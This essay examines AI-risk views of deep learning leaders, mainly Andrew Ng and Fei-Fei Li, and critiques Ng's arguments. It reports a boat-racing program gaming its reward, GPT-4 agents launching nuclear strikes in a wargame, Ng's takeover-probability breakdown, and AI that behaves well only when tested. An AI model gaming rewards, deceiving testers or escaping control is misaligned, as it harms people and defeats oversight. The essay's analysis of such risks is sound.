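# How the Second Generation of Deep Learning Leaders Views AI Risk

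## Who these researchers are and how they are connected

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) behind today's chatbots, image recognizers and game-playing programs. Its best-known pioneers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, worked on it for decades while most AI researchers pursued other approaches. A younger group then turned it into an industry, and seven of its members are now unusually influential in the debate over how dangerous AI is: Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei. They disagree sharply. Ng thinks fear of an AI takeover is premature and harmful, while Amodei, who runs one of the leading AI companies, wants the whole industry to slow down, including his own company.

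### The basic terms

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Numbers that stand for the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, go into a first layer of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple transformation (replacing negative values with zero, for instance) and passes the answer to the next layer. A "deep" network has many layers. Training usually begins with random weights. The computer runs examples through the network, measures the error L, and moves every weight w a small step in the direction that reduces it:

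w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes, and η sets the size of the step. After enough repetitions on enough data, the network gets good at the task. Much of the worry about AI starts from the fact that nobody writes down the rules for a task such as recognizing a cat, or can easily read them off the finished weights.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Definitions differ, so two people who both expect AGI by 2030 may be predicting quite different systems. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.

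Misuse is harm that people do with an AI model that is doing what they want. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives the example of someone who uses a model to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and it can fail without anyone intending harm. In 2016 Amodei and Jack Clark, then colleagues at OpenAI, described a program that learned to play a boat-racing video game. The developers rewarded it for points, assuming it would earn them by racing. Instead, it circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the course, but the program still outscored human players by about 20% on average. This was harmless in a game, but the fear is that the same gap between reward and intention could arise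 in a system with real powers that people may not be able to correct or switch off.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, whatever the cause. A terrorist's engineered virus that killed everyone would count, and so would a superintelligent system that pursued a badly chosen goal and kept people from ever regaining control. A cyberattack that closed a city's hospitals for a week would be terrible but too small to count. Someone can therefore take AI's harms very seriously and still give existential risk little weight.

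### Seven careers

| Person | Training | Teacher | Laboratories founded or led | Office in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Ng | Doctorate in computer science, Berkeley | Michael Jordan | Google Brain; Baidu's AI labs | Managing general partner of AI Fund and head of DeepLearning.AI (as of 2025) |
| Fei-Fei Li | Physics at Princeton; doctorate in electrical engineering, Caltech | Pietro Perona, with Christof Koch | Stanford AI Lab; Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute; World Labs | Executive vice president and chief scientist of AMD |
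| Demis Hassabis | Computer science at Cambridge; doctorate in neuroscience, University College London | Eleanor Maguire | DeepMind; Isomorphic Labs | Chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet |
| Shane Legg | Doctorate on the theory of machine intelligence, Lugano | Marcus Hutter | DeepMind | Chief AGI scientist of Google DeepMind (as of 2025) |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Left Oxford without a degree | None | DeepMind; Inflection AI; Microsoft AI | Chief executive of Microsoft AI (as of August 2026) |
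| Ilya Sutskever | Doctorate in computer science, Toronto | Geoffrey Hinton | OpenAI; Safe Superintelligence | Chief executive of Safe Superintelligence (from July 2025) |
| Dario Amodei | Physics; doctorate in biophysics, Princeton | Michael Berry | Anthropic | Chief executive of Anthropic |

Older biographies of several of these people are now out of date. The Stanford Sustainability Forum's *Fei-Fei Li* (March 2026) lists Li as chief executive of World Labs, a company she co-founded in 2024 to build AI that understands three-dimensional space. The chipmaker AMD completed its $8.2 billion purchase of World Labs in mid-November, and Li now reports directly to AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026).

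Hassabis's move matters more for the debate about risk. On August 5, 2026, he stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the lab's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president, reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai and Hassabis explained the change to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted to hand over daily operations to have time for the big picture. Pichai wrote that the two had long been discussing a role that would let Hassabis focus fully on the future of AGI. Hassabis also planned to give more time to Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, which he still leads.

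The change came during a bad summer for Google, though. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Gemini 3.5 Pro, Google's next flagship model, was months behind its June launch target. Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of the Gemini models, had left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Hassabis, had gone to Anthropic. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) added that several employees had publicly resigned over an April deal that lets the US military use Google's technology. None of this is evidence that Google pushed Hassabis out. Nolan describes the change as formalizing a shift away from daily management, which fits Hassabis's own remark that the Gemini models had been in other hands "for a while". The staff notes don't settle the question, because a company would be expected to publish similar notes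 whether or not he was pushed out. Hassabis now advises on Google's most powerful models, but someone else runs the lab that trains them, so he has had less direct say over how cautious Google is when he has spoken about caution since August.

### From ImageNet to Baidu

Li wrote her 2005 doctoral thesis on how people and machines recognize objects and scenes. The thesis lists Perona, a computer vision researcher, as her advisor and Koch, a neuroscientist, as a committee member, while her CV, Li (2011), in *Fei-Fei Li*, lists Koch as a second advisor. In 2009 she and her colleagues launched ImageNet, a database that grew to about 14 million labeled photographs. In a yearly contest that followed, programs trained on roughly 1.2 million examples and then sorted pictures into 1,000 categories.

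Sutskever was then a student of Hinton's in Toronto. In 2012 he, Hinton and a fellow student, Alex Krizhevsky, entered the contest with AlexNet, an eight-layer network that they trained on two gaming graphics cards. Its error rate, the share of images for which the correct label was not among its five best guesses, was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Networks of this general type dated from LeCun's work in the 1980s, but Sutskever's team had far more labeled data and computing power, along with some better training techniques. The result made the test Li had built famous, and the size of the gap persuaded much of the field to switch methods within a few years.

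A RE-WORK conference biography dates Sutskever's doctorate to 2012, but the thesis itself is dated 2013. He also did a short postdoc at Stanford in the group of Ng, whose views on risk are now far from his. Sutskever's old university home page, *Ilya Sutskever*, confirms the postdoc but doesn't give its length. The encyclopedia article *Ilya Sutskever*, a weaker source, puts it at about two months in 2012. He then joined Hinton and Krizhevsky in a small company, DNNresearch, which Google bought in 2013, and went to work at Google Brain.

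Ng took his doctorate at Berkeley under Michael Jordan, who had studied neural networks in the 1980s and later became better known for statistical machine learning. Ng then taught at Stanford. In 2011 he, Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado started Google Brain as a deep learning project inside Google. The next year its researchers fed ten million unlabeled still images from YouTube videos to a network running on 16,000 processor cores, and one of the network's units came to respond to cats' faces. Fortune (2015) credited that result with starting mainstream interest in deep learning, though AlexNet did more to interest researchers. In May 2014 the Chinese search company Baidu hired Ng as chief scientist to run its AI laboratories in Sunnyvale and Beijing.

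Amodei came to the field through Ng. He had moved from theoretical physics to biology at Princeton after his father died of a rare illness. He measured the signals of whole populations of retinal cells there, then studied tumor proteins at Stanford. The biology was so complicated that he began to doubt people could ever understand it unaided. AlexNet was one of the results that made him think AI could help, according to NDTV. A 2025 profile in the newsletter Big Technology says that Ng, who had a budget of $100 million, approached Amodei, who then applied. Ng's team was unsure what to do with an applicant from biology until Greg Diamos, an early member, read the code Amodei had written at Stanford and urged the others to hire him. Amodei started in November 2014. In a November 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described this as when he "first joined the AI world".

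Amodei's first project was speech recognition. As a newcomer, he asked what would happen if the team made the network bigger, gave it more data and trained it for longer, and each change helped. He did not measure the effect precisely at the time, but this was an early, informal version of what researchers now call scaling laws, the observation that a model's performance improves predictably as its size, data and computing power grow together. For a while he thought the effect might be specific to speech recognition. He changed his mind around 2017 because of early language models, and he names Sutskever as perhaps the first person to reach a similar view.

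Ng and Amodei both co-wrote *Deep Speech 2*, the Baidu team's 2015 paper on this work. Both had seen the same curves showing that bigger networks work better, so their later disagreement over risk is unlikely to come from one of them having missed that evidence.

### Four laboratories

Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the stated aim of building AGI, and Google bought it in 2014. Hassabis and Legg had met at University College London, where both were doing neuroscience research. Suleyman was a friend of Hassabis's younger brother. While at Google, Sutskever worked with DeepMind on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and co-wrote the paper that introduced it. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, which Ng had helped to start, to form Google DeepMind under Hassabis.

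OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Sutskever among its founders. Musk feared that Google would control the technology. According to Big Technology, he gathered possible recruits, including Amodei, for a dinner at a hotel in Menlo Park. Amodei was unsure about the new organization and chose Google Brain, but after ten months there he joined OpenAI in 2016 to work on safety. He and Sutskever were colleagues for the next four years. Amodei rose to vice president of research and led the work on GPT-3, the 2020 language model that preceded ChatGPT. According to Big Technology, the project used 50 to 60% of the company's computing power.

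Anthropic came out of a split at OpenAI. Amodei left in December 2020 with his sister Daniela, Jack Clark, the researcher Chris Olah and a handful of others, and they founded Anthropic in early 2021. The two camps had fought over when to release models and how OpenAI should present itself. Amodei told Big Technology that a company's leaders have to be people "whose motivations are sincere", while some at OpenAI saw his emphasis on safety as a bid for control of the company. Sutskever stayed until 2024, then left to co-found Safe Superintelligence.

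OpenAI was founded partly out of distrust of Google, and Anthropic partly out of distrust of OpenAI. Several of these people responded to concerns about who was building AI by starting another AI company.

### Why "second generation" is a loose label

Only Sutskever did his doctorate under one of the three pioneers. Ng's and Li's advisers worked in neighboring fields. Legg's 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, drew on Hutter's mathematical theory of an ideal intelligent agent. That theory describes what a perfect learner with unlimited computing power would do, and it does not require neural networks.

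Hassabis and Amodei trained in other sciences. Hassabis was a chess prodigy and then a video game designer before he studied memory in Maguire's laboratory. In 2007, Hassabis, Maguire and their colleagues showed that people with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus, a brain region needed for forming memories, also had trouble imagining new experiences. Amodei finished a doctorate and then did postdoctoral work in biology before he took a job in AI.

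Suleyman is included because of the laboratories he has founded and run, though he is not a researcher. He studied philosophy and theology at Oxford, left at 19, helped set up a telephone counseling service for young Muslims, and worked on human rights policy for the mayor of London. At DeepMind he led the application of its technology, including in hospitals, and much of its work on ethics and policy. This background may help explain why he writes about AI mostly as a problem for governments and institutions.

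## Andrew Ng: fear of AI takeover is premature and does harm

Ng's best-known remark about AI risk is a joke about Mars, which he told in several versions in 2015 and 2016 while he ran Baidu's AI laboratories. He has since added a probability estimate, an experiment and an accusation against his own industry. His conclusion has hardly changed, but some of his newer reasons for it are better than his earlier ones.

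### The Mars comparison

The fullest version is in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, a 2015 interview. The reporter asked Ng about warnings from Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking that AI might wipe out humanity. Ng answered that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said that in a few hundred years people might have colonized Mars and pollution there might be killing them, which would be an urgent problem, but nobody could usefully work on it now. He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he didn't know which.

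The blog post *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023) quotes another version from the same year, in which Ng said there was "a big difference between intelligence and sentience" and put killer robots in the far future. He made the comparison again on March 9, 2016, at the Structure Data conference in San Francisco, the day after AlphaGo won its first game against Lee Sedol. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he accepted that robots might one day be intelligent enough to worry about. He had no objection to a committee studying the question, but said "I don't want to be on it". In a 2016 Quora answer, which HuffPost republished as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, he pointed out that people hadn't even landed on Mars yet.

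Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. AI that could threaten humanity is a very long way off.
2. Nobody yet knows how to do useful work on preventing the danger.
3. AI will soon cause other problems, above all lost jobs, and people can do something about those.
4. So effort spent on evil AI today is wasted, and it draws attention away from the problems that are coming soon.

The claim that the danger is far off is easily confused with the claim that no one can usefully work on it yet, but either could be true without the other. Astronomers, for example, could start work tomorrow on a comet due in two centuries. When the interview came out, a commenter in the forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI is short for "unfriendly AI") noticed that others there were mostly arguing about how soon the danger would come, while Ng had briefly objected that he saw no fruitful problem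 to work on.

Ng had some evidence for his claim about time. He told Splinter that translation programs had processed far more English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way and that human-level AI would need new ideas. This was a reasonable inference in 2015, but it doesn't show how long those ideas would take to arrive. Ng partly acknowledged this on Quora, where he wrote that his group was hoping for a breakthrough in learning from unlabeled data and that nobody could predict when one would come. Nobody could therefore be confident that the breakthrough was centuries away. In August 2026 he put AGI decades rather than centuries away on a strict definition, according to NetEase's *吴恩达最新播客:AI 恐慌是被制造出来的* (2026), a Chinese summary, with long English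 quotations, of a podcast interview.

He offered much less support for the claim about tractability. He said the danger was so far away that he didn't know how to work on it productively. Because this objection depends on the danger being far away, it weakens if the danger gets closer.

Ng's view on jobs has changed most. He once wanted people to worry about job losses instead of killer robots, but now he thinks they exaggerate the threat to jobs. In 2015 he thought machines might displace workers much faster than industrialization had displaced farm workers. Higginbotham wrote that at the 2016 conference Ng expected AI to replace jobs within a couple of years and suggested a basic income, or paying people to study. Ten years later he says there will be no "job apocalypse". The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026) reports his view that AI can do perhaps 30 to 40% of the tasks in many jobs, and that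 this makes the remaining human work more valuable.

### Russell's reply

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who works on how to keep AI under control, answered the joke in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He began with the claim about time. If astronomers found a large asteroid that would hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a defense, because nobody could know in advance how long it would take to build. Similarly, if AGI were 40 years away and a reliable method of control took 50 years to find, work on it should have started ten years ago. Ng never estimated how long finding a solution would take, so a distant arrival date alone doesn't show that the work can wait.

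Russell then turned to the Mars joke, which works because hardly anyone is trying to move billions of people there. But governments and companies were already putting huge resources into more capable AI, with very little thought about what would happen if they succeeded. Russell wrote that a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat on arrival.

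This is a good correction, because overpopulation would be a late side effect of a successful colony, while settlers would need air from the first day. Making sure a very capable AI system does what people intend is more like supplying air than preventing overpopulation.

But Russell's version also assumes that we know what to prepare for. Mars planners can list what settlers need because scientists understand human bodies and know what the Martian atmosphere contains. Ng's best reply is that nobody in 2015 could have written such a list for AGI, since nobody knew what kind of system it would be. Much of the early worry was about programs that pursue a fixed goal people give them, whereas chatbots learn largely by imitating human text. Someone who had spent 2015 designing safeguards for the older kind of program might have had to start again. Russell (2023) draws the same distinction in *Written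 Statement of Stuart Russell*, but he thinks imitation makes things worse, because nobody can tell what goals it has produced.

There was productive work to do within two years of the interview, though, which counts against Ng. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Legg, published a way to train a program from human judgments. People compared pairs of short clips of the program's behavior, a second network learned to predict which clip they would prefer, and the program then trained with that prediction as its reward. The researchers tried it on simulated robots and video games. The method, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, became a standard way of making chatbots helpful and harmless, and Ng now credits it with much of their safety. This doesn't mean that the same method will control systems much smarter than the people judging them.

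### Asking the people who worry

In 2015 Ng could present fear of AI as something felt mainly by people who didn't build it. He no longer could after May 30, 2023, when Hinton, Bengio and many other researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter to readers of his newsletter, Ng (2023) wrote that he respected the signers but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He accepted that it posed risks of bias, inaccurate output, job displacement and concentration of power. He also felt an "ethical responsibility to keep an open mind", and promised to talk to people who believed there was a risk of extinction and report back.

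Ng talked to Hinton that June. *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*, in Analytics India Magazine, reports that they discussed the need for AI researchers to reach something like the consensus of climate scientists, because otherwise outsiders can pick whichever expert suits them. They also discussed whether chatbots understand what they say, and Hinton argued that they do. To predict the next word well, a model has to build features of words and work out how those features interact, which he considers much more than counting which words occur together. Whether they do understand matters for Ng's case, because he later argued that current models are safe partly because they know what people want from them. But a model that understands people that well might also be good at misleading them, so the point doesn't clearly favor either man.

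Ng reported back at Halloween in The Batch's *Feel the Fear! AI Turns Deadly, Data Disappears, Criminals Clone Voices*. The two main dangers people had described to him were that someone might use AI to make a biological weapon and that an AI system might inadvertently drive humans extinct, as humans have done to other species. He found the arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". He thought they amounted to "it could happen", and he could no more disprove them than he could prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens here to kill everyone.

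It is fair to ask for specific steps, but Ng's comparison to aliens has the same flaw as his comparison to overpopulation on Mars, because nobody is working to bring about either one, while companies are spending billions of dollars to develop AI.

### One in ten million

On December 6, 2023, Ng, Russell and Bengio were among the speakers at a private US Senate forum on AI risk and "doomsday scenarios". There Ng supplied the specific steps himself. Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, broke an AI takeover into three events and guessed an upper limit for the chance of each over the next 100 years:

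| Event | Ng's estimate |
|---|---|
| A top AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity | Less than 1 in 1,000 |
| Other leading systems fail to notice it and raise the alarm or stop it | Less than 1 in 100 |
| It gains the means to kill everyone, such as access to nuclear weapons | Less than 1 in 100 |

Multiplied together, these give 1 in 10,000,000. At that rate, this cause would lead to human extinction about once in a billion years. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and its assumptions debatable, but he believed the risk was "vanishingly small". He wanted government agencies to do this calculation properly for each kind of catastrophe.

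The method is sound, and it is more useful than an unexplained p(doom), the informal name for a person's estimated probability of an AI catastrophe. But the steps can't simply have their everyday probabilities. For events A, B and C in sequence, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

and the "given" parts matter a lot here. Suppose a leading system really has gone rogue. Then safety training has failed in a way that its developers missed, and rival systems trained by similar methods may have the same fault or miss it too. Suppose it has also got past all of those rivals. It is then probably very capable, and better placed than usual to get hold of weapons. With 1 in 10 for each of the later steps, the answer rises a hundredfold, to 1 in 100,000. With 1 in 10 for all three it is 1 in 1,000, which is ten thousand times Ng's figure.

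His reason for the first estimate also covers only the models of 2023, while the estimate extends to 2123. He wrote that advanced systems already knew that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm.

### Trying to get GPT-4 to start a nuclear war

In *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, Ng (2023) described a small test he had run of the claim about current models. Developers can give GPT-4, the OpenAI model he used, a list of functions, which are actions the model can ask other software to carry out. Ng gave it a function that would supposedly trigger global thermonuclear war but was connected to nothing. He then told the model to reduce carbon dioxide emissions, adding that humans were the biggest cause of them. The setup follows the classic story of a harmless goal that goes wrong, and anyone can try it.

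Ng tried many times with different wordings, but GPT-4 never called the function. It chose other options, such as a publicity campaign about climate change. He concluded that models are now "smart enough to know" that by default they should obey the law and do no harm, and that a badly worded goal is very unlikely to cause extinction by accident.

The trial is decent evidence against the crudest version of the fear, since a widely used model in 2023 did not take an instruction so literally that it killed everyone. But it is weak evidence that the probability of such a failure is very low, even for that model and that kind of prompt. If a model behaves safely in all n independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, so fifty safe attempts would still be compatible with a failure rate of 6%. Ng didn't say how many attempts he made, but he would have needed about 3,000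 to support a rate below 1 in 1,000 in this one setting. No number of attempts on GPT-4 could settle how a later, more capable model would behave over weeks of unsupervised work.

Dazed's *AI chatbots are worryingly enthusiastic about nuclear war* describes a wargame in which language models ran the foreign policy of imaginary countries. Each turn they chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack, and some GPT-4 agents launched nuclear strikes. In the original study, the most alarming answers came from a raw version of GPT-4 that had not been tuned into a polite assistant. This partly supports Ng, since tuning seems to help a great deal. But the raw model had presumably been trained on just as much text about law and nuclear war as the tuned one, so information about what people want wasn't enough to make it behave well.

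### The dangers he takes seriously

Ng does not think AI is harmless. The doomsday risk that he thinks most deserves study is deliberate misuse, especially to make a biological weapon. He doubts that AI helps much with this, and his reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a tool speeds up a share p of a job by a factor s, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

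Ng gives the example of a tool that helps with 10% of the effort. Even if the tool made that part instant, the other 90% would remain, and the job would go only about 1.1 times as fast. Planning is one part of an attack, and the experiments, manufacturing and release are still hard.

Applying Amdahl's law here assumes an attacker who could eventually do every step alone. If AI helps with the step that stops most would-be attackers, more people could finish, which may matter more than speed. Ng comes close to granting this. He wrote that AI could make a real difference if it exposed specialized procedures that weren't publicly known, and that developers should then keep such material out of training data. He would also require companies that make biological organisms to screen their customers more strictly. He proposed watching drug companies for an early warning, since they should become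 able to produce many new cures quickly and cheaply before terrorists can produce weapons. But new drugs need years of clinical trials, so that warning could come late.

Ng is more optimistic about hacking. He told the senators that if AI makes software flaws easier to find, defenders benefit because they can fix them. He made an exception for unequal fights, such as a foreign government with advanced AI against a regional bank, and wanted government to help the weaker side.

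### Who gains from the fear

Ng thinks the extinction arguments are poor and that money partly explains their popularity. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model doesn't want a competitor to give away a similar one. If it can persuade governments that AI is dangerous enough to need licenses or heavy reporting, the rules will burden newcomers and open-source projects most. Open-source projects publish models for anyone to use and change. Economists call this regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped to serve the firms it is supposed to restrain. In his Senate statement, Ng said large companies want to "pull up the ladder". He added that nonprofits can raise money from fear, and individuals can win attention and speaking fees.

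Hinton took this personally. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reported that after Ng made the charge in a newspaper interview, Hinton replied, "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat". That is a good answer to a charge about motives, and Ng has always said that many of the people who worry are sincere. The larger problem with the charge is that people's motives don't settle whether their claims are true. Licensing could entrench big companies and extinction could still be a real risk. Ng's own commercial interests in AI don't make him wrong either.

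He also argues that the fear itself does damage by taking up lawmakers' limited time and putting young people off. For the second claim, he offered only what he had heard from high school students on courses by Kira Learning, a company his own fund backs, which is weak evidence. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) gave a bigger example. He wrote that oil companies spread fear of nuclear power for years, and that the world burned more fossil fuel as a result, causing millions of early deaths from air pollution. Russell draws the opposite lesson from nuclear power. He argues that the disasters at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima held it back, so people who want the benefits of a technology should care most about preventing accidents. The two explanations are compatible, and neither shows whether AI is more or less dangerous than people think.

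Ng made his latest and bluntest statement on extinction on September 17, 2026, when he told Bloomberg TV that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). He said the industry had stoked such fears earlier in the boom to win publicity and shape regulation, and was doing so again. He wanted engineering risks to come first. Nine days earlier, an Anthropic researcher had resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, in a post that reached 150 million views and prompted many imitations.

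Regulatory capture is a poor explanation for that wave. A researcher who quits and publicly attacks an AI company is unlikely to be part of its lobbying campaign, and Constantin wrote that her outlet's own reporting had found imitation, not coordination. She also noted that the European Union's AI Act lists loss of control in the same paragraph as weapons, hacking and major accidents. This shows that European lawmakers took both kinds of risk seriously, but not that they were right to do so.

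### Motors, blenders and aircraft

Ng wants governments to regulate applications of AI instead. He told the senators that an electric motor is a technology, while a blender or a car with a motor in it is an application. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could run a bioweapons laboratory or an armed drone, so governments regulate medical devices and weapons, not motors. He thinks they should likewise drop rules based on how much computing power went into a model and regulate medical software, lending, self-driving cars and social media, with stricter rules for products that reach more people. He also wants large platforms to share data with government agencies, academics and journalists to expose harms that might otherwise stay hidden, such as a romantic chatbot that manipulates lonely users for profit.

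This works well for a chatbot in a clinic. It works less well for a model that can act by itself, because such a model, unlike a motor, can decide what to do. In Ng's own experiment, one added function turned a general-purpose model into a military application, and the model chose whether to use it. Open models pose a further difficulty, because removing their safety training is "trivially easy", as Russell told the same forum, and a criminal who has done so won't follow the rules for particular applications. Ng replies that openness makes software safer, because anyone can find and fix its flaws. That is often true of ordinary code, but a network's weights are much harder to read.

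Ng's broadest argument compares controlling AI to flying an airplane. He made it in July 2023 on the podcast Eye on A.I. (2023) and again in August 2026, when an interviewer raised Bengio's worry that nobody could control an AI smarter than people. In the passage that NetEase quotes, Ng answered that nobody can fly an airplane perfectly, because the wind pushes it around. Some early airplanes crashed and people died, but engineers learned from the crashes, and most passengers now board without much fear. He argued that people will never control AI perfectly either, but they can increase its abilities carefully, measure what goes wrong in a controlled setting and correct it.

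This is a much better argument than the Mars joke, since it doesn't depend on AGI being far away. It is also Ng's best answer to Russell. A sensible Mars program would send a small crew, find out what fails and fix it before sending more people, so nobody has to plan all of humanity's air supply before the first rocket leaves.

Russell also uses aviation as an example, but he argues that AI developers should meet the same standard as aircraft manufacturers, who must satisfy regulators that an aircraft is safe before it carries passengers. He adds that aircraft engineers understand their parts mathematically, while the inner workings of a trained network are still largely a mystery. Ng's method needs failures that are small enough to survive and clear enough to learn from. After a crash, investigators can examine the wreckage without worrying that the airplane is deceiving them. An AI system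 that behaved well only while people were testing it would give its developers much less evidence of what went wrong.

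## Fei-Fei Li: judge AI by what it does to people now

Like Ng, Li thinks human extinction gets too much attention. But she worries more than he does about what AI is already doing to people, and in 2025 she co-led a report for California's governor that takes catastrophic risk seriously.

### Dignity and agency

Li calls her approach human-centered AI. In a magazine interview, *AI is a tool, and its values are human values* (Frueh, 2024), she explained that tools have no values of their own, so the people who build and govern AI are responsible for what it does. They should look at its effects on individuals, communities and society. AI can give a person new opportunities or take away a job, and it can help a community or deepen the bias against it. It may help cure diseases, and it may also flood a democracy with disinformation.

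According to notes on one of her talks, *Dr. Fei Fei Li on World Models*, Li argued that people inspired AI, people create it and, above all, it affects people. She concluded that human dignity and agency must be central to how people develop, use and govern AI. Agency here means the ability to make your own decisions and act on them.

Li has looked after ailing parents for three decades, and she told Frueh that there are not enough people to do this work. She would like AI to alert someone when a patient falls, or to watch for changes in lab results. That would probably pass her test, since patients would be safer and nurses would have more time for them. But a hospital could also use a camera that detects falls as an excuse to cut nursing jobs, and filming a sick person all day threatens their privacy. So her test, much like Ng's distinction between motors and blenders, applies mainly to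 how people use a system, and both are hard to apply to a model that acts by itself.

Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute grew out of this idea. Li worked at Google Cloud in 2017 and 2018, and she recalled in *Fei-fei Li shares her view on spatial intelligence* (2025) that around then AI "became a human problem". She returned to Stanford and co-founded the institute in 2019. If AI should be judged by its effects on people, computer scientists can't judge it alone, so the institute works across disciplines and puts a lot of effort into educating policymakers and businesses.

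It also compares language models, though Li says it lacks the resources to do this as well as she would like. She told Frueh that she doesn't know exactly how ibuprofen works, but the public trusts it because public and private researchers have tested it. She wants the public sector to help test AI in the same way, which is why she campaigned for the National AI Research Resource, a public supply of computing power, data and training. In June 2026 Li told Scientific American that computing, data and talent were rapidly concentrating in private companies, and that this was not sustainable. This concentration also leaves fewer outsiders able to check for AI's other harms.

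Li also often talks about jobs. She believes AI will raise productivity but says this doesn't automatically bring shared prosperity, a point she repeated in Hoover Institution's *Fei-Fei Li on Curiosity, Audacity, and the Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to Huxiu's Chinese transcript of that interview, she was most pained that the technology was leaving teachers behind. In 凤凰网's *AMD李飞飞首次发声* (2026), a transcript of another interview, she asked people to stop saying that AI will "replace" them and to think of it as something that augments them. She added that this was at least what she hoped AI would be.

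War is a harder case. In 2018 Google had a Pentagon contract, Project Maven, to analyze drone footage. Gioino (2026) recounts in *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles* that Li backed the deal in internal emails while urging colleagues to keep any mention of AI out of the announcement. She told The New York Times that working on a project she thought would weaponize AI was "deeply against my principles". In November 2026 she said it was unrealistic to expect armed forces not to use AI. Asked whether military use or the technology industry's refusal to help was more dangerous, she declined to take a side.

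She hasn't necessarily contradicted herself, because someone can refuse to build weapons and still expect others to build them. But few uses of AI affect human dignity more than choosing whom to bomb, and her test didn't produce an answer on this that she was willing to give.

### Two exchanges with Hinton

Li's dataset made Hinton's network famous, and the two are old friends. In October 2023, five months after Hinton left Google to warn about AI, they discussed responsible AI on stage in Toronto. Hinton thought digital systems might be a better form of intelligence than brains, because many copies of a model can each learn something different and share it all. He feared people could lose control of such systems. Li treated this as a serious question, but she gave more weight to disinformation, lost jobs, bias and privacy. Stanford HAI's *AI Pioneer Fei-Fei Li* summarizes an interview from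 that fall in which she said she was "more concerned about the risks that are here and now".

Hinton and Li disagreed more openly in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. Hinton told the audience that people wouldn't be able to keep much smarter systems submissive. The only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, so he wanted developers to give AI something like "maternal instincts". Li, who also spoke there, said this was the wrong way to frame the problem. She said nobody should have to give up their dignity just because a tool is powerful.

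Hinton was predicting that AI will become smarter than people and asking what might save us if it does, while Li was saying what people should insist on. Someone could agree with Li that nobody should surrender control and still share Hinton's worry that people might lose it anyway. Zhao (2025) reports that Li made a similar statement that December, saying that AI will remain a tool and that the steering wheel must always be in human hands. Hinton would presumably like people to keep control too, but he doubts that it will be possible.

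### Science, science fiction and AGI

Before an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Li asked governments to base AI policy on science rather than science fiction. She meant that they should start from what current systems can do, not from visions of utopia or apocalypse.

Her distrust of the term AGI is part of the same complaint. She considers it a marketing term that nobody has properly defined. Researchers have wanted to build thinking machines since Alan Turing's time, and she sees no scientific line at which AI stops and AGI begins. TechDefused's *Godmother of AI Fei-Fei Li on AGI* reports that she thinks the term obscures more than it clarifies. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, she said she doesn't engage with the term.

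Li is right that the term "AGI" is vague, but dropping it doesn't remove the worry. People don't need to agree on what AGI means to investigate separately whether AI systems could run a company, design a virus or resist being switched off.

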